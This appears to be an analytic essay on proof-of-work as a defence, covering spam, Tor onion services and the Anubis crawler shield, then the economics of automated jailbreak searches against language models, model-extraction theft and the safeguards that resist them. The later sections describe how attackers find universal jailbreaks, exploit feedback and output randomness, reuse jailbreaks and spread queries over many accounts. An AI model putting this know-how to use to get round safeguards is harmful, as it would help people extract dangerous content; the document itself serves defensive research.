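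A fast hash avoids that problem but favours fast machines. Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, noted that a puzzle taking ten seconds on a 3 GHz Pentium could take an hour or more on a Palm Pilot, a pocket organiser of the time. Memory-bound puzzles narrow this gap by making the solver look up data all over a large memory. Solving time then depends mainly on memory speed, which varies much less between machines than processor speed does. In 2003 Dwork, Andrew Goldberg and Naor published puzzles of this kind that took the slowest machines only four times as long as the fastest.

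In 2020 the developers of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations by passing their traffic through a chain of relays, went looking for a puzzle that servers could check very quickly and that graphics cards could not solve much faster than ordinary processors. A designer's account, the Tor Project's *DoS protection for onion services*, compares the candidates on one processor thread and a mid-range graphics card:

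| Puzzle | Checks per second | Memory to solve | Memory to check | Graphics card's speed relative to the processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equi-X | 19,600 | 1.81 MiB | under 20 KiB | under 50% |
| RandomX-Tor | 2,200 | 1,041 MiB | 1,041 MiB | 10% |
| Argon2 | 1,020 | 2 MiB | 2 MiB | about 300% |
| Yespower | 780 | 2 MiB | 2 MiB | about 200% |

The Equi-X figure in the last column is an upper limit, since nobody had written a graphics-card version, and the Argon2 and Yespower figures are estimates. The Argon2 row shows why password functions don't suit this job. Even with only 2 MiB of memory, far less than anyone recommends for passwords, a check took about a millisecond, and the graphics card was three times as fast as the processor. More memory would reduce the card's advantage but make checking even slower. RandomX-Tor, a cut-down version of a cryptocurrency puzzle, resisted graphics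 cards very well but would have used over a gigabyte of memory on every server just for checking.

Equi-X avoids the conflict by using a problem whose answers are much easier to check than to find. The solver computes 65,536 hashes of 60 bits each and looks for eight that add up to zero, ignoring any overflow beyond 60 bits. To find them efficiently, it has to hold the list in memory and repeatedly pair entries whose sums end in zeros. The server recomputes only the eight hashes in the answer and adds them, which takes about 50 microseconds.

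Equi-X has the same structure as an older puzzle, Equihash, which graphics cards solve up to 100 times as fast as processors. Equi-X therefore randomly generates a new hash function for every attempt. A graphics card would need a new program every few milliseconds, which takes away its main advantage. The list is also small enough to fit in a processor's cache, the fast memory on the chip.

An early version of Equi-X combined the eight hashes with XOR, under which two equal values cancel to zero. Some of the random hash functions produced many equal values, and a hundred of these were enough to build more than 180 billion valid answers with almost no computation. Replacing XOR with addition fixed this flaw. The designer did not try to rule out custom chips, reasoning that one would cost over $1 million to develop and that Tor could make it worthless by changing the puzzle in a software update.

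### How hard an email puzzle would have to be

Laurie and Clayton calculated how difficult a puzzle would have to be to stop spam, starting with a spammer who buys computers. A $500 machine that lasts a thousand days costs 50 cents a day, and electricity and a share of an internet connection bring the total to at most a dollar. At 0.005 cents per message, a low but common price for sending spam in 2004, the machine had to send 20,000 messages a day to pay for itself. A puzzle that took 4.3 seconds per message would have kept it from making a profit.

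But a puzzle would also make spam scarcer, so spammers could charge more. They had once charged 0.1 cents a message, and Laurie and Clayton thought advertisers could afford to pay that again. About three recipients in 100,000 bought something, so the advertiser would pay $33 per sale, and a mortgage lead was worth $50. At 0.1 cents a message, a spammer with 100 machines could make a daily profit of $100 by sending 2,000 messages from each. Limiting a machine to 2,000 messages in the 86,400 seconds of a day requires a puzzle that takes 43.2 seconds.

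The average honest machine sent about 60 messages a day, not counting mailing lists, which Laurie and Clayton exempted. The limit of 2,000 is 33 times that average. However, spammers would buy machines that solve puzzles quickly, while honest people would use whatever they already owned. The smallest speed ratio anyone had achieved between fast and slow machines was four, which reduces the limit for a slow machine to only about 8 times the average.

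Spammers could use other people's computers, which they controlled through viruses, instead of buying their own. In early 2004 one virus, MyDoom, infected one in 85 customers of a large British internet provider, which would equal three million machines worldwide at the same rate. Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million. To reduce spam to 1% of legitimate mail, a puzzle would have to take each of these machines 346 seconds per message, limiting it to 250 messages a day. That is about four times what the average honest machine sent. Reducing spam to 0.1% would require a limit of 25 messages a day, which is below that average.

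Averages also hide the honest people who send the most mail. Laurie and Clayton studied the mail that about 50,000 customers of the British provider sent on one weekday. Of these customers, 93.5% sent fewer than 60 messages. A limit of eight times the average would have blocked some mail from 0.62% of customers, and a limit of four times the average would have done so for 1.56%.

The hourly figures were worse, because a spammer's machine solves puzzles around the clock, while many people switched on their computers shortly before sending their mail. Spread evenly over the day, the two daily limits come to 83 and 11 messages an hour, which would have held up about 5% and 13% of customers respectively. Laurie and Clayton concluded that requiring a puzzle for every email could work only if the gap between honest and hostile senders were many orders of magnitude. Password guessing has a gap of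 that size between honest users and attackers.

### Pricing by reputation

In *When Proof of Work Works*, Liu and Camp (2006) accepted Laurie and Clayton's argument and proposed setting the puzzle difficulty by each sender's record. A new sender would solve 350-second puzzles. After 14 messages without a complaint, the puzzles would drop to 10 seconds. If a filter identified a message as spam, the sender would return to the 350-second puzzles for the next 14 messages.

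In Liu and Camp's simulation, spammers whose messages the filter caught 99% of the time spent an average of 349 seconds of computing per message, while honest senders whose messages it wrongly flagged 1% of the time spent 52 seconds. Spammers would gain nothing by replacing an address that had a bad record, because new senders start with the higher work requirement. That requirement also applies to honest new senders, who would need about 82 minutes of computing to send their first 14 messages.

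The result is much more sensitive to false accusations than to missed spam. Even at a 1% error rate, one honest message in eight comes soon enough after a mistake to require a hard puzzle, which accounts for most of the honest average of 52 seconds. At 5%, that average would rise to about 184 seconds. A filter that recognised only 30% of spam would still give a constant spammer hard puzzles for 99% of messages.

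So the scheme can work, but only with a filter that almost never flags legitimate mail and a way to recognise a sender from one message to the next. With the 99% filter in the simulation, there seems little reason for the recipient to use puzzles instead of deleting the spam. Puzzles would be more useful alongside a filter set so cautiously that it misses a lot of spam.

### Tor's adjustable price

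Tor can't build up reputations for its users because its purpose is to keep them anonymous. Some websites, including whistleblowing platforms such as SecureDrop, run as onion services, which are reachable only through Tor and hide the site's location as well as the visitor's. Each connection request makes the service build a route through several relays, so an attacker can overwhelm it with a flood of requests that take little computation to send. The service can't block the attacker's address because it never sees one, and it can't use a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs, until it has already built the route.

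In August 2023 the Tor Project released a proof-of-work defence based on Equi-X. The rules in the Tor Project's *Common protocol* work like an auction. A visitor's software may attach a puzzle solution to its request, and the request's "effort" is the amount of work behind that solution. The service queues requests and handles those with the highest effort first, taking the oldest first when several are equal. Requests without a solution count as zero effort, and the service rejects invalid solutions outright. When the queue overflows, the service discards the half with the lowest effort.

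The service also publishes a suggested effort, which starts at zero, and reviews it every five minutes:

- If it has had to drop requests that offered more than the suggestion, or if such requests are piling up, it raises the suggestion. The new value is either the old one plus one or the total effort queued in that period divided by the number of requests served, whichever is larger.
- If the queue is nearly empty, it lowers the suggestion by a third. A service that stays idle returns to zero, and visitors then solve nothing.

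Visitors can put in more effort than the service suggests. After a failed attempt, their software doubles its effort, or raises it by half once it has reached 1,000, up to a maximum of 10,000. *Introducing Proof-of-Work Defense for Onion Services*, a Tor blog post (pavel, 2023), put the solving time at 5 to 30 milliseconds at first and up to about a minute under heavy attack.

Puzzles are better suited to defending against denial-of-service attacks than to stopping spam. A visitor needs one connection, but an attacker who wants to shut everyone out has to fill the service's whole capacity for as long as the attack lasts. Services accept about 250 requests a second. To crowd out a visitor whose solution took one processor core a minute, an attacker must submit 250 solutions of at least equal effort every second, which would occupy around 15,000 similar cores.

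Lee, Kim and Kang (2025), in *Onions Got Puzzled*, tested the defence by attacking their own onion service on the live network for 24 hours with 30 cores. Most visitors hit the browser's 90-second limit when the puzzle was off, but waited only a few seconds longer than the usual ten or so when it was on. Lee and colleagues suggest that onion services can use puzzles partly because their visitors are used to waiting. Ordinary websites connect in two or three seconds, and the burden on honest users has kept puzzles from catching on there since researchers first proposed them against floods in 1999.

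However, Lee and colleagues found that an attacker can turn the automatic adjustment against honest visitors by making a service appear congested when it is not, which raises the suggested effort for everyone. This attack costs a couple of dollars an hour, less than a hundredth of the price of a conventional flood. In their tests, a desktop computer waited over 30 seconds on average during the attack and failed to connect about a tenth of the time. The average wait exceeded 90 seconds on both a mid-range phone and an older, slower one.

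The Tor Project acknowledged the problem. Lee and colleagues attribute it to a trade-off that better programming cannot remove. Attackers can easily trick a service into demanding more work from visitors if it reacts to the first sign of congestion, but waiting for stronger evidence makes the service easier to flood. They proposed an adjustment rule with a single setting that lets each operator choose how to balance these risks. A service that could recognise individual visitors might avoid the trade-off by demanding more work only from suspicious ones, as Liu and Camp proposed for email, but an onion service has to publish one difficulty level for all visitors.

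### Anubis and the AI crawlers

The most widely visible use of proof-of-work on ordinary websites is Anubis, a program from the Canadian developer Techaro that shields sites from crawlers collecting text to train AI models. Before a new visitor can reach the site, Anubis gives the browser a Hashcash-style puzzle. The browser must find a number that, when appended to a challenge string, gives a SHA-256 hash beginning with enough zeros. The difficulty setting is the number of zeros required in hexadecimal, where each digit is four bits, so the default of 4 requires 16 zero bits and an average of 65,536 tries. The browser then receives a cookie that admits it for a week.

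Techaro's challenge page, *Making sure you're not a bot!*, says the work is negligible for one person but adds up for a mass scraper. It calls Anubis "a hack" to be used until Techaro has better ways of recognising automated browsers.

In August 2025, the security researcher Tavis Ormandy estimated in *Anubis* how much computation it would take to access every website protected by the software of that name. He counted each of the software's 11,508 GitHub stars as one protected website. Google's smallest cloud machine, which is free to use, computes about two million SHA-256 hashes a second, so it could gain a week's access to all 11,508 sites in about six minutes.

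That estimate assumes that crawlers keep their cookies, and many apparently don't. The speed gap between crawlers and browsers doesn't depend on cookies. In *Who does Anubis actually stop?* (July 2026), Farid Zakaria estimated that a compiled program solves the default puzzle in 1.3 milliseconds and a browser running JavaScript takes 130 milliseconds. At difficulty 5, which takes 16 times as many tries, the times are 20 milliseconds and 2 seconds. These figures are rough because they rely on assumed hashing speeds, and people wait longer than the computation takes because the page also has to load and reload. Still, an honest user's browser is about 100 times slower than the compiled program by this estimate, a far wider gap than the factor of four that Laurie and Clayton already found troublesome.

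Memory-hard puzzles could close most of that gap, but this would probably not be enough. In an August 2025 Hacker News discussion, reproduced on the website frontpage, a commenter called jsnell estimated that a server core costs about one cent an hour. If honest users will wait a couple of seconds, a solution costs a crawler roughly a thousandth of a cent, even if the crawler has no speed advantage. Each solution then gives the crawler access to hundreds or thousands of pages. The cost stays low because honest users won't wait much longer, and a better algorithm would not change that.

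Despite this arithmetic, Anubis worked well at first. In March 2025 Slashdot reported that only about 3.2% of requests to the code server of GNOME, a free desktop system, got past the puzzle. This was probably because many crawlers were simple programs that downloaded pages without running the code in them, so they never attempted the puzzle, whatever its difficulty. But one website operator, in a later Hacker News thread that frontpage also reproduces, found that the work itself also mattered. When Anubis switched to a different JavaScript test without proof-of-work, the operator's server was overloaded again, and switching back to the puzzle solved the problem. The operator guessed that the bots had a time limit for each page.

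Defenders of Anubis also argue that its puzzle is mainly a way to give visitors an identity they cannot discard without solving another puzzle. This argument does not depend on the price of computing. Crawlers avoid ordinary rate limits by sending each request from a different internet address. With Anubis in place, a crawler must either solve a new puzzle for every address or keep presenting the same cookie, and a site can count the requests made with each cookie.

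Codeberg, a code-hosting community in Berlin, announced in August 2025 that the crawlers seemed to have learned to solve Anubis's puzzles. Anubis had kept them out until then, according to Briefly's *Codeberg beset by AI bots that now bypass Anubis defense*, and their return slowed the site so much that it resembled a deliberate attack.

*Creepy crawlies* (Ryabitsev, 2026) gives a fuller account from kernel.org, which hosts the Linux source code. When the site adopted Anubis at difficulty 4, the bots stopped coming immediately, but a few months later they returned and solved the puzzles. Konstantin Ryabitsev, the site's administrator, raised the difficulty to 5, which took phones a few seconds and made them uncomfortably warm. After a few more months, the bots were solving those puzzles too. By August 2026 the site was receiving about six million requests a day for individual code changes.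 Anubis still stopped 66% of them, but 33% came with a solved puzzle, and Ryabitsev estimated that only about 2% of the site's traffic was legitimate.

The administrator, posting on social media as Ryabitsev-Prime, wrote that difficulty 6 would make the site usable only to "extremely patient people". At the speeds Zakaria assumed, a browser would need 34 seconds on average, and one visitor in 20 would wait more than 100 seconds. A compiled program would need about a third of a second. Part of the problem is that each step in Anubis multiplies the work by 16, whereas Tor's scale rises evenly and allows small adjustments. Finer steps would have let Ryabitsev raise the difficulty more gradually, but users' patience would still have limited how high it could go.

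Getting into kernel.org must cost the crawlers very little. If they solved a fresh difficulty-5 puzzle for each of the two million requests that got through every day, they would need about 280 hours of computing a day on machines like Ormandy's, which would cost less than $3 at jsnell's price. The site may well use more computing power to serve the crawlers than they use to get in, because 14 to 16 of its 90 processor cores do nothing but prepare pages for scrapers, for a total of at least 336 core-hours a day.

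They may not even pay that much. The requests now arrive from millions of home and mobile connections, each of which makes four or five requests and disappears. Many probably pass through televisions and other devices with apps that quietly rent out the owner's connection. Ryabitsev does not know whether the devices solve the puzzles or pass them to a central server. If the devices solve them, their owners are paying for the work, much as the owners of hijacked computers would have in Laurie and Clayton's second calculation.

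Anubis is still useful to kernel.org. It turns away four million requests a day, which saves the servers a lot of work, and a site that only needs to stay online benefits from every request it doesn't have to serve. But Anubis would be a failure for an operator who needed to keep every scraper out.

### When work functions make sense

In the later Hacker News thread, according to frontpage's copy, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek argued that proof-of-work is the wrong tool against scrapers, however well Techaro builds it. He accepts it for passwords, where the attacker does almost all of the work, and for spam, because spammers send millions of messages in the hope of a single sale. He also accepts it in Bitcoin, where it serves a different purpose and synchronizes the network's participants. A scraper gets something it wants from every page it downloads, so there are no failed attempts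 whose work the puzzle would multiply. Honest readers, who in Ptacek's view far outnumber the bots, also do more of the total work.

The claim about numbers does not hold everywhere, since nearly all requests to kernel.org come from bots. Ptacek is also more optimistic about spam than Laurie and Clayton's figures support. Spammers waste most of their messages, but each message cost them so little, and honest people sent so many, that the waste left too little room to set a proof-of-work charge that would deter spammers without also stopping honest senders.

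Neither objection changes the main point, which is that the effect of proof-of-work depends on how many attempts each success requires. A scraper needs about one, while a spammer in 2004 needed around 33,000 messages per sale, which was still too few for proof-of-work to deter spam.

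## How many attempts an automated jailbreak search needs

In published tests, automated jailbreak searches needed between about ten and nearly 200,000 attempts per success. At the low end, the attacker resembles a web scraper, who gains something from almost every request, and adding work to each attempt would hardly matter. At the high end, a jailbreak takes several times as many attempts as the 33,000 messages a spammer sent for each sale in 2004. The number for a given model depends mostly on its safeguards, but also on who is searching and what the testers count as a success.

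### What one attack consumes

Xu and colleagues measured the "overhead" of 13 published attack methods in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. For an attack that takes *N* rounds, the overhead is

*T* = Σ (prompt tokens in round *i* + output tokens in round *i*), summed from *i* = 1 to *N*.

This total covers the target model and any other model the attacker uses. Xu and colleagues recorded the elapsed time in the same way.

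They ran all 13 methods against Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. The method that used the fewest tokens averaged 889 per forbidden request, and the one that used the most averaged 444,005, about 500 times as many. The median was about 13,800. Times ranged from 10 seconds to 11 minutes.

An attack that uses few tokens per request can still need many per success if it usually fails. One method used 28,800 tokens per request but worked on only 11% of requests, so it needed roughly 260,000 tokens per success. The method that used the fewest tokens worked on 57.5% of requests and needed about 1,500 tokens per success.

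Spending more did not reliably raise the success rate either. The most expensive method succeeded at least 91% of the time on six of the ten models in the survey, but never on three of the others. The cheapest method succeeded between 28% and 80% of the time on all ten.

Newer models resisted the attacks better on average, though not all of them did. The average success rate over the 13 methods was 62% for Mistral 7B, from 2023, and 17% for OpenAI's o1-mini, but it was also 62% for Qwen3-235B, from 2025. But an attacker can choose the best method, which succeeded 68.5% of the time on o1-mini.

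These totals don't show how many queries reached the target, which is the number that a charge per query would multiply.

### From three cents to no success at all

Early searches needed few queries. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, describes a 2023 method that was presented in its original paper as finding jailbreaks "in twenty queries". On average, it found a successful prompt in 34 seconds for about three cents in fees, running on an ordinary processor. In one set of tests, Robey limited it to 90 candidate prompts per forbidden request. A rival method needed specialised hardware and usually far more time.

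By 2026 the differences between models had become very large. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models for FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group. They assembled 1,000 candidate jailbreaks at random from 67 known techniques, and an experienced attacker put together another 500. In the first round they tried every candidate on 40 forbidden requests, eight from each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Promising candidates went on to further rounds. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least three-quarters of the 72 requests in a field.

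Of the 1,000 random candidates, 63 were universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 were for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first round took 40,000 attempts per model, or about 630 attempts per universal jailbreak for Grok and 2,200 for Gemini, not counting later rounds. The average cost was $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

None of the 1,500 candidates worked against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in 60,000 first-round attempts on each model. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak for either model this way would cost over $14,000, if one exists among the combinations they sampled from. Finding none in 1,000 random tries is still consistent with a success rate of up to about three in a thousand, at 95% confidence.

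Robey's three cents and FAR.AI's $58 measure different things, because the first bought an answer to one request and the second a jailbreak that works on most requests in a field. Timm and colleagues break the cost of a universal jailbreak down as

price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate.

The last factor barely matters for passwords, because a single comparison confirms a correct guess, but a universal jailbreak must be tested on many requests. Timm and colleagues calculate that a test needs 103 attempts to pass candidates with a true success rate of 75% at most 5% of the time and those with a rate of 85% at least 80% of the time. They estimate that an attacker who gives every candidate the full test spends about 5 to 11 times as much as one who drops weak candidates early.

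### Each answer can guide the next attempt

Timm and colleagues left out searches that learn from the target's replies, which are the more common kind. In Xu and colleagues' catalogue, 24 of the 34 attack methods need such feedback.

Feedback can greatly reduce the number of guesses an attacker needs. A wrong guess at a password of eight lower-case letters normally eliminates only one of 209 billion possibilities. If the login page showed which letters were right, an attacker could find each letter separately and would need at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses. A work factor high enough to offset that reduction would make logins slower than users would tolerate.

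A model's replies are much vaguer than this, but they still help an attacker. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's early reasoning models with an automated attacker that received a description of the target's behaviour after each failure. The attacker had up to 25 attempts per topic. On a standard set of misuse topics, it consistently succeeded within a few attempts, although the researchers doubted that all of these answers broke OpenAI's rules.

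Giving attackers less information does not necessarily stop them. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that a fully automated search had defeated Anthropic's classifiers when the attacker could see only whether the system blocked each input.

Prior knowledge also shortens a search, just as a list of common passwords shortens password guessing. In FAR.AI's test, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. A charge just high enough to deter the random search would therefore be far too low to deter the expert.

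### Chance and the definition of success

Repeating a password guess gives the same result, but a language model's output is usually partly random, so an attack that fails once may work the next time. Xu and colleagues ran each of 13 methods ten times on each of 12 questions. Only one question gave mixed results with the most consistent method, while all 12 did with the least consistent, yet the least consistent method had the highest average success rate across the ten models.

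If each run of a prompt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At *p* = 20%, the chance of at least one success in ten runs is 89%. A failed prompt may work on a later run, so an attacker has reason to retry it before giving up, whereas a password cracker can discard a wrong guess after one try.

A stricter definition of success raises the number of attempts needed. Cunningham and colleagues report that only four of the 13 high-risk vulnerabilities testers found in Anthropic's older classifiers produced answers to all eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. By that standard, a success took about 174,000 attempts instead of 53,000.

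Automated judges also make errors. Timm and colleagues had people label 600 responses and compared the labels with their automated judge's verdicts. After rechecking the disagreements, they concluded that the judge had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other responses. Their test probably missed some working jailbreaks, so finding a universal jailbreak may take fewer attempts than they counted.

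### One success, many uses

A salt forces a password cracker to start again for each account. Language models have no comparable protection. A provider normally runs the same model and filters for all its customers, so a prompt that works from one account will usually work from another. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares a universal jailbreak to a reusable key.

Reuse spreads the cost of the search over every answer:

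cost per answer = search cost ÷ (people × requests per person × success rate) + price per query ÷ success rate

Suppose someone pays $278 for a universal jailbreak of Gemini 3.1 Pro that works on three-quarters of requests. One person who makes 72 requests gets 54 answers, and the search adds $5.15 to the cost of each. If 100 people share the prompt and each makes 72 requests, they get 5,400 answers and the search adds about five cents to each. A defence that made the search ten times as expensive would raise the added cost to 51 cents per answer. If every answer required its own search, as every salted password does, the searches for 5,400 answers would cost about $1.5 million.

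Sharing a jailbreak also makes it easier for the provider to find and block. Timm and colleagues expected well-known prompts to work poorly if copied word for word, because providers patch them, so they adapted the underlying techniques instead. According to the trade publication CybersecAsia, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic says its updated classifier blocks that attack more than 99% of the time. If one try in a hundred still gets through, an attacker needs about 100 queries per answer on average.

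Patching a jailbreak is more like changing a leaked password than adding a salt. It stops further reuse, but only after the provider learns of the jailbreak, and it doesn't affect the answers people already have.

### How far better safeguards raise the count

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures expert time instead of attempts. The institute's testers, who work with the AI companies, look for a universal jailbreak that gets answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. They have found one in every system they have tested, but the time this takes has risen for some models. In biological misuse tests of two leading models released six months apart, an expert used a publicly known weakness to break the first in 10 minutes, but needed more than seven hours and a new jailbreak to break the second.

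Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas, and other topics can be much easier to jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by institute researcher Davies (2025), gave times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute also found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (*R*<sup>2</sup> = 0.097). It attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

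Anthropic's tests provide both hours and attempts. Its first constitutional classifiers, from 2025, withstood over 3,700 hours of attacks by human testers, with only one fully successful jailbreak, according to the UK AI Security Institute. For the 2026 successor, Cunningham and colleagues used a bounty programme supported by HackerOne, a company that organises security testing by outsiders. Participants looked for one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The results for the four systems they compared were:

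| System | Attempts | High-risk finds | Attempts per find | Computing cost relative to the oldest system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 100% |
| One filter that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 150% |
| Cheap filter first, larger one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 28% |
| Production version, which also reads the model's internal signals | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% |

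The one high-risk find against the production version took its discoverer 30 hours. Nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Participants together spent an estimated 1,736 hours and averaged about 114 attempts an hour. At that pace, the tester who made the high-risk find would have made around 3,400 attempts, and the UK institute's expert would have made about 800 in a seven-hour search. These conversions are crude, but they show that a skilled attacker may need far fewer attempts than the average suggests.

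The improvement from 53,000 to 198,000 attempts per find is also uncertain. If the production version were no better than the oldest system, testers would be expected to find about four vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, but there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The results also depend on the participants' skill. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, with substantial effort and automated tools.

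Still, these filters appear to have made attacks take more attempts even as the computation they need fell by 96%, which a work factor cannot do. The production version refuses only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. A work factor adds computation to every query from honest users, whereas a better filter barely affects them unless it blocks them by mistake. There may be a limit to how little computation a filter can use. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under a cryptographic assumption, for some models no input filter much faster than the model itself can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

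A model that resists one kind of jailbreak search may not resist another. FAR.AI's test found no universal jailbreaks in the GPT-5.6 model family. According to the security firm Penligent's summary of the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI's own safety report, testers from the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round before release, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the attacks they reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. FAR.AI tried a fixed list of candidates, while skilled testers can adapt to what they see, so the 60,000 failed attempts from the list are weak evidence of how long an expert would need.

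### When the defender pays for more computation

AI developers already have a setting that resembles bcrypt's cost parameter. They can let a reasoning model work through more intermediate steps before it answers each query. This extra work, known as inference-time compute, runs on the developer's servers and is meant to make each jailbreak attempt less likely to succeed, so that an attacker needs more attempts.

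Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested the idea on o1-preview and o1-mini in January 2025. Forty human testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of compute without knowing which level they faced. They tried to make the model break its rules on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism or self-harm, until they had 20 working prompts for each level. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. They needed about 16 at each of the three levels in between, so protection did not rise steadily with compute.

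The researchers then tried the prompts found at each reasoning level on the other four. At the lowest level, 36% of the prompts from the other levels worked, compared with 19% at the highest. More reasoning seems to make jailbreaks harder to reuse as well as harder to find, although some prompts may have failed by chance.

The clearest gains came on tasks with unambiguous rules. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while an attacker tried to make it answer 42. The attacker's success rate for a fixed amount of effort fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

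On misuse topics, however, the automated attacker with 25 attempts succeeded as easily when the model used a lot of compute as when it used little. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, since much of the information the attacker wanted also has legitimate uses, and the model's rules may allow it to answer a request that shows no harmful intent. Longer reasoning helps a model apply its rules, but it cannot fix rules that allow a harmful answer.

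Some inputs can also weaken the defence by making a model reason less, whereas no password guess can reduce the work bcrypt does. A developer can at least watch for unusually short reasoning.

Later work on open models found similar limits. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, varied the reasoning allowance from 100 to 16,000 tokens. With the larger allowance, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of the instructions that attackers had hidden in its input, up from 35%. But extra reasoning made no clear difference to how often models refused harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them throughout.

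More reasoning can do harm if users can see it, because the steps may contain what the final answer leaves out. If each token has at least a chance *p* of revealing something forbidden, the chance that at least one of *L* tokens does so is at least 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*L*</sup>. If *p* is one in 10,000, this minimum is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. When Wu and colleagues judged the visible reasoning instead of the final answer, longer reasoning lowered the models' scores on harmful requests by 20% to 40%. They caution that forbidden material in the reasoning is not always useful to an attacker in practice.

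One explanation for the uneven results, from *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), is that extra reasoning helps mainly when a model already resists attacks fairly well. In the paper's experiments, a model that reads both images and text gained little from more reasoning until the researchers trained its image-reading component to withstand manipulated images. After that, the same increase in compute made the model significantly more robust. A developer with weak safeguards would therefore get little protection from extra reasoning, however much compute it used.

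## What a puzzle would add to the cost of querying a model

The extra reasoning in OpenAI's tests ran on the developer's servers, but a puzzle would run on the computer of whoever sends the query. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of proof-of-work against jailbreak search. The closest tested design defends against model theft, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its answers to many queries.

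### Harder puzzles for suspicious users

Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, set out to make thieves work hard while ordinary customers noticed little. They protected small image classifiers, such as one that reads handwritten digits from a collection called MNIST. Their system handles a query in four steps:

1. Estimate how much the answer would reveal. The defender splits the training data into 250 parts and trains a separate "teacher" model on each. The teachers vote on the query. If nearly all of them agree, the answer reveals little about the training data, and if they split, it reveals more.
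2. Add the estimate to the user's running total, and compare that total with what an ordinary user would have reached after the same number of queries.
3. Convert the difference, *x*, into a solving time that grows as *a<sup>x</sup>*, and set a Hashcash puzzle that takes about that long. The model's owner chooses *a*.
4. Check the solution with a single hash and release the answer.

The estimate in the first step comes from differential privacy, a mathematical way of measuring how much an output depends on any one training record. It rests on the chance that random noise added to the votes would change the winner:

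½ × Σ erfc((*n*\* − *n<sub>i</sub>*) / 2σ), summed over the losing labels.

Here *n*\* is the number of votes for the winning label, *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number for another label, and σ is the size of the noise. The function erfc falls from 1 towards 0 as the lead grows. With σ = 10, the setting for MNIST, a vote of 130 to 120 gives about 24%, and a vote of 240 to 10 gives almost zero.

Thieves often lack images of the kind the model learned from, so they send unrelated or synthetic ones. The teachers disagree about those, and the thief's total climbs. The MNIST results show how much depends on this:

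| Source of the queries | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user, real digits | 10,000 | 73.6 s | 83.9 s | 98.4% |
| Knockoff attack, unrelated photographs | 10,000 | 73.6 s | 21,283 s | 98.7% |
| DataFree attack, synthetic images | 2 million | 14,375 s | 276,904 s | 95.2% |
| MixMatch attack, real digits | 8,000 | 58.9 s | 67.1 s | 99.5% |

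The ordinary user waited 14% longer, well within the researchers' limit of twice the original time. Knockoff, the attack for thieves who lack suitable data, took 289 times as long, nearly six hours instead of a little over a minute. But MixMatch, whose queries look like an ordinary user's, barely slowed down and produced the best copy of all. The researchers report in an appendix that it needed only 100 queries to make a copy with 98% accuracy.

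Counting queries would not have distinguished the ordinary user from the Knockoff attacker, since both sent 10,000. Both could also train an accurate copy, so the whole defence depends on the estimate in the first step.

That estimate also takes server time. Labelling 64 MNIST images took 0.21 seconds without it and 0.46 seconds with it. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the time rose from 0.25 to 2.17 seconds. The server needs the estimate to set the puzzle, so it has to do this computation before the user has done any work, which gives an attacker a way to overload the server. Simpler estimates based on the model's own confidence added almost no time, but an attacker can predict them more easily.

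### Many accounts

The running total is kept per account, so a thief could spread the queries over many Sybil accounts. Dziedzic and colleagues give two answers. The first is that the thief still has to solve puzzles on every account. This answer is weak because each new account starts with no excess and gets easy puzzles, so splitting the queries avoids the steep penalty in the third step.

Their second answer is to drop the running total and set each query's puzzle difficulty by how much that query reveals on its own. Splitting the queries would then not reduce the work. They left building and testing this version to future work.

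This problem arises in practice for language models. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that campaigns to copy Claude used more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 accounts. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which many honest customers presumably exceed.

### Telling a searcher from a customer

A puzzle calibrated to slow jailbreak search would need a signal that separates people looking for jailbreaks from everyone else. The vote of 250 teacher models cannot supply that signal, because no provider would train 250 large language models for this purpose. The vote also measures what an answer reveals about training data, which has little to do with whether the answer is dangerous.

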